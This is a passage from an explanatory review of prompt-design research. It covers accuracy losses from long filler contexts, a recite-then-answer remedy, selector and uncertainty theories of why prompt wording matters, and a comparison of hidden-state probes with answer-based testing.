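Du and colleagues give the range of drops across their experiments as 13.9% to 85%, although Llama's drop in school maths was only 12.3 points. MMLU gives the clearest result, because the model copied the text as well as before but answered far fewer questions correctly. "Perfect retrieval" is still too strong a description, because the model could copy the evidence when asked but may not have retrieved it properly when it had to answer straight away.

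To test whether the essays were distracting the model, the researchers replaced them with blank space, and later stopped the model from attending to the filler at all. The model could then attend only to the evidence and the question, as in the short version, but the evidence and question were still far apart. With a gap of 30,000 tokens, Llama still lost 50 points on adding variables and 21 on MMLU. Competition for attention can't explain these losses, which the researchers connect to earlier work suggesting that training leaves models worse at handling some positions than others.

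Llama still lost 20 points on adding variables and 19 on MMLU when the evidence was right next to the question, after 30,000 tokens of blank space. Moving the baker's line to the bottom of a long prompt may therefore help less than deleting the filler.

Filler mostly hurt larger models of the time less. With blank space as filler, GPT-4o lost at most 8.5 points on any task, and Gemini 2.0 improved on school maths. However, a Claude model lost 67.6 points on MMLU. The cause of that drop is unclear because the researchers didn't test whether these three models could still copy the evidence.

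Their remedy has two steps. The model first copies the relevant text from the long prompt. It then receives a new prompt that contains only this copy and the question. On school maths with essays as filler, this had a large effect on Mistral 7B:

| Filler tokens | Answer directly | Recite first |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 70.6% | 76.2% |
| 7,500 | 43.4% | 66.7% |
| 15,000 | 41.6% | 69.1% |
| 26,250 | 35.5% | 66.7% |

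Reciting first gained 31.2 points with the most filler and 5.6 points with none, so not all of the benefit comes from shortening the prompt. The gains for GPT-4o were much smaller on RULER, a test with many documents. Accuracy on one of its two question sets rose by 4 points at 32,000 tokens and by 2.2 at 128,000. Accuracy on the other set didn't change at 128,000.

The method depends on the model copying the right text, because anything it leaves out is missing from the second prompt. Du and colleagues report no RULER results for the open models because copying failures made those models do worse with the method than when they answered directly. Their evidence that the model could find the information came from asking it to copy the text, not from a probe.

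### Two theories of why wording matters

Two theories try to explain more generally why some prompts work better than others. Zhang, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *Why Prompt Design Matters and Works*, describe a prompt as a selector. In their account, a model's hidden state holds n bits of information about a task, but each written step of reasoning can put only s of them into words. The prompt determines which ones. They estimate the number of possible choices as

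C(n, s) = n! / (s! (n − s)!)

If the hidden state has 10 bits and each step has room to write down 3, there are 120 ways to choose which 3 to write. In one example, the model has to find legal moves in a chess game. If the prompt tells it to write out the board after every move, it only has to update the last position, but if it is told to write down the number of pieces instead, it has to work out the board again from the whole list of moves.

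The theory is right that writing out intermediate results can help, as it did in Yu's arithmetic problems, since models have only a limited number of layers in which to calculate without writing anything down. But it wrongly assumes that later steps lose whatever the model doesn't write down. Later tokens can still attend to earlier hidden states. Writing a result down helps mainly because the model can then use it from the first layer onwards.

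The formula is also a poor measure of how hard it is to find a good prompt. Two wordings may lead the model to write down the same information, and a single step can combine several values into one, such as a sum. The paper reports that searching for the best prompt can improve performance on reasoning tasks by over 50%, but this is consistent with any theory in which some prompts are better than others. A stricter test would use probes to check whether the board becomes harder to decode when the model writes down only the number of pieces.

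The other theory concerns how much a prompt leaves open. Zhang, Verma and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding the Relationship between Prompts and Response Uncertainty in Large Language Models*, assume that a model first infers what the prompt is about, then chooses the meaning of its answer, and finally puts that meaning into words. They prove that the uncertainty about the meaning falls as the prompt contains more relevant information. For a complete prompt, the uncertainty that remains in the answer is

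H(answer | meaning) + E

The first term covers different ways of saying the same thing, and E covers the model's imperfections. For example, if a user's request for "the task" could mean any of four people, naming the baker removes 2 bits of uncertainty.

The proof relies on entropy averaged over possible prompts, so a particular piece of relevant information can still make a model less certain. If a doctor's first description makes one diagnosis 90% likely and another 10%, the uncertainty is 0.47 bits. Adding a relevant symptom that makes them equally likely raises the uncertainty to 1 bit, even though the doctor was right to mention it.

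At least for small models, the restatement experiment contradicts another of the theory's assumptions, that the model extracts all the information in the prompt. The original prompt already stated the right pair, so repeating that pair added no new fact, yet accuracy rose from 0% to 99.8%. Before the repetition, Qwen strongly preferred a wrong word, whereas the theory would suggest it was uncertain. Neither theory explains the drops with masked filler, because masking leaves the available text unchanged.

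The experiments behind the uncertainty theory fit its general claim. The researchers took 100 medical and 100 general multiple-choice questions, replaced more and more of the words with spaces, and sampled 100 answers to each question from six models. Accuracy fell and the answers generally varied more. In other tests, answers also varied more when the researchers added irrelevant sentences or split a prompt of fixed length among several tasks. These results support giving relevant details and cutting unrelated ones, and a user can repeat the tests without access to hidden states.

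### Comparing probes with ordinary testing

Most of the advice with good evidence behind it came from studying answers.

| Advice | What supports it | Did it need a probe? |
|---|---|---|
| Repeat the important fact near the question | Higher accuracy in small models | No |
| Have the model copy the evidence, then answer from the copy | Higher accuracy, if it copies the right text | No |
| Add relevant details and remove unrelated text | More accurate or more consistent answers | No |
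| Pick the phrasing with the best compliance score | A direction related to phrasing | Yes, but for familiar types of instruction only |
| Ask a question when the probe predicts failure | Better detection of errors, little overall gain | Yes |

One experiment by Luo and colleagues compares a probe with a method based on the model's output. The student asked its questions before it began to solve the problem, which amounts to adding text to the prompt. The researchers chose the questions by probe score, by the probability the model assigned to each, or at random.

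| Questions added | Qwen3-1.7B, GSM8K | Qwen3-1.7B, MATH-500 | Qwen3-4B, GSM8K | Qwen3-4B, MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 84.8% | 74.8% | 92.7% | 82.1% |
| Chosen by the probe | 85.5% | 76.3% | 90.3% | 73.6% |
| Chosen at random | 76.3% | 61.9% | 42.2% | 10.9% |
| Most probable | 24.6% | 59.6% | 61.3% | 34.6% |

The probe was by far the best way to choose a question, but it was useful mainly for avoiding harmful ones, since asking no question worked about as well for the smaller model and better for the larger one. This pattern may not hold everywhere. On the 30 AIME problems, asking the most probable questions raised Qwen3-4B's score from 33.3% to 60.0%, and the paper gives no result for the probe there.

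A fair test of probes for prompt writing would start with several wordings of each task and compare methods of choosing among them. One method would use probe scores. The others would use the model's output probabilities, a classifier that sees only the text, or a small trial in which someone checks the model's answers. Every method should have the same number of labelled examples and the same amount of compute, including the compute used to train the probe. The experimenter would then measure the model's accuracy on new tasks with the wordings each method chose.

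To test whether a probe can help people write better prompts, a study has to compare different wordings of the same task. Suppose a model solves one task 90% of the time and another 20% of the time, whatever the wording. A probe that detects which task is harder would predict success well but wouldn't help anyone choose a prompt. Di Cicco, for instance, didn't test the program-success probe on different wordings of one task.

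Small trials can also mislead, because the best-scoring of 20 wordings may just have been lucky. If a wording succeeds 80% of the time, its measured accuracy on 100 examples has a standard error of 4 points. A probe could have an advantage when answers are long, expensive to produce or hard to check, because it can score a prompt before the model writes anything.
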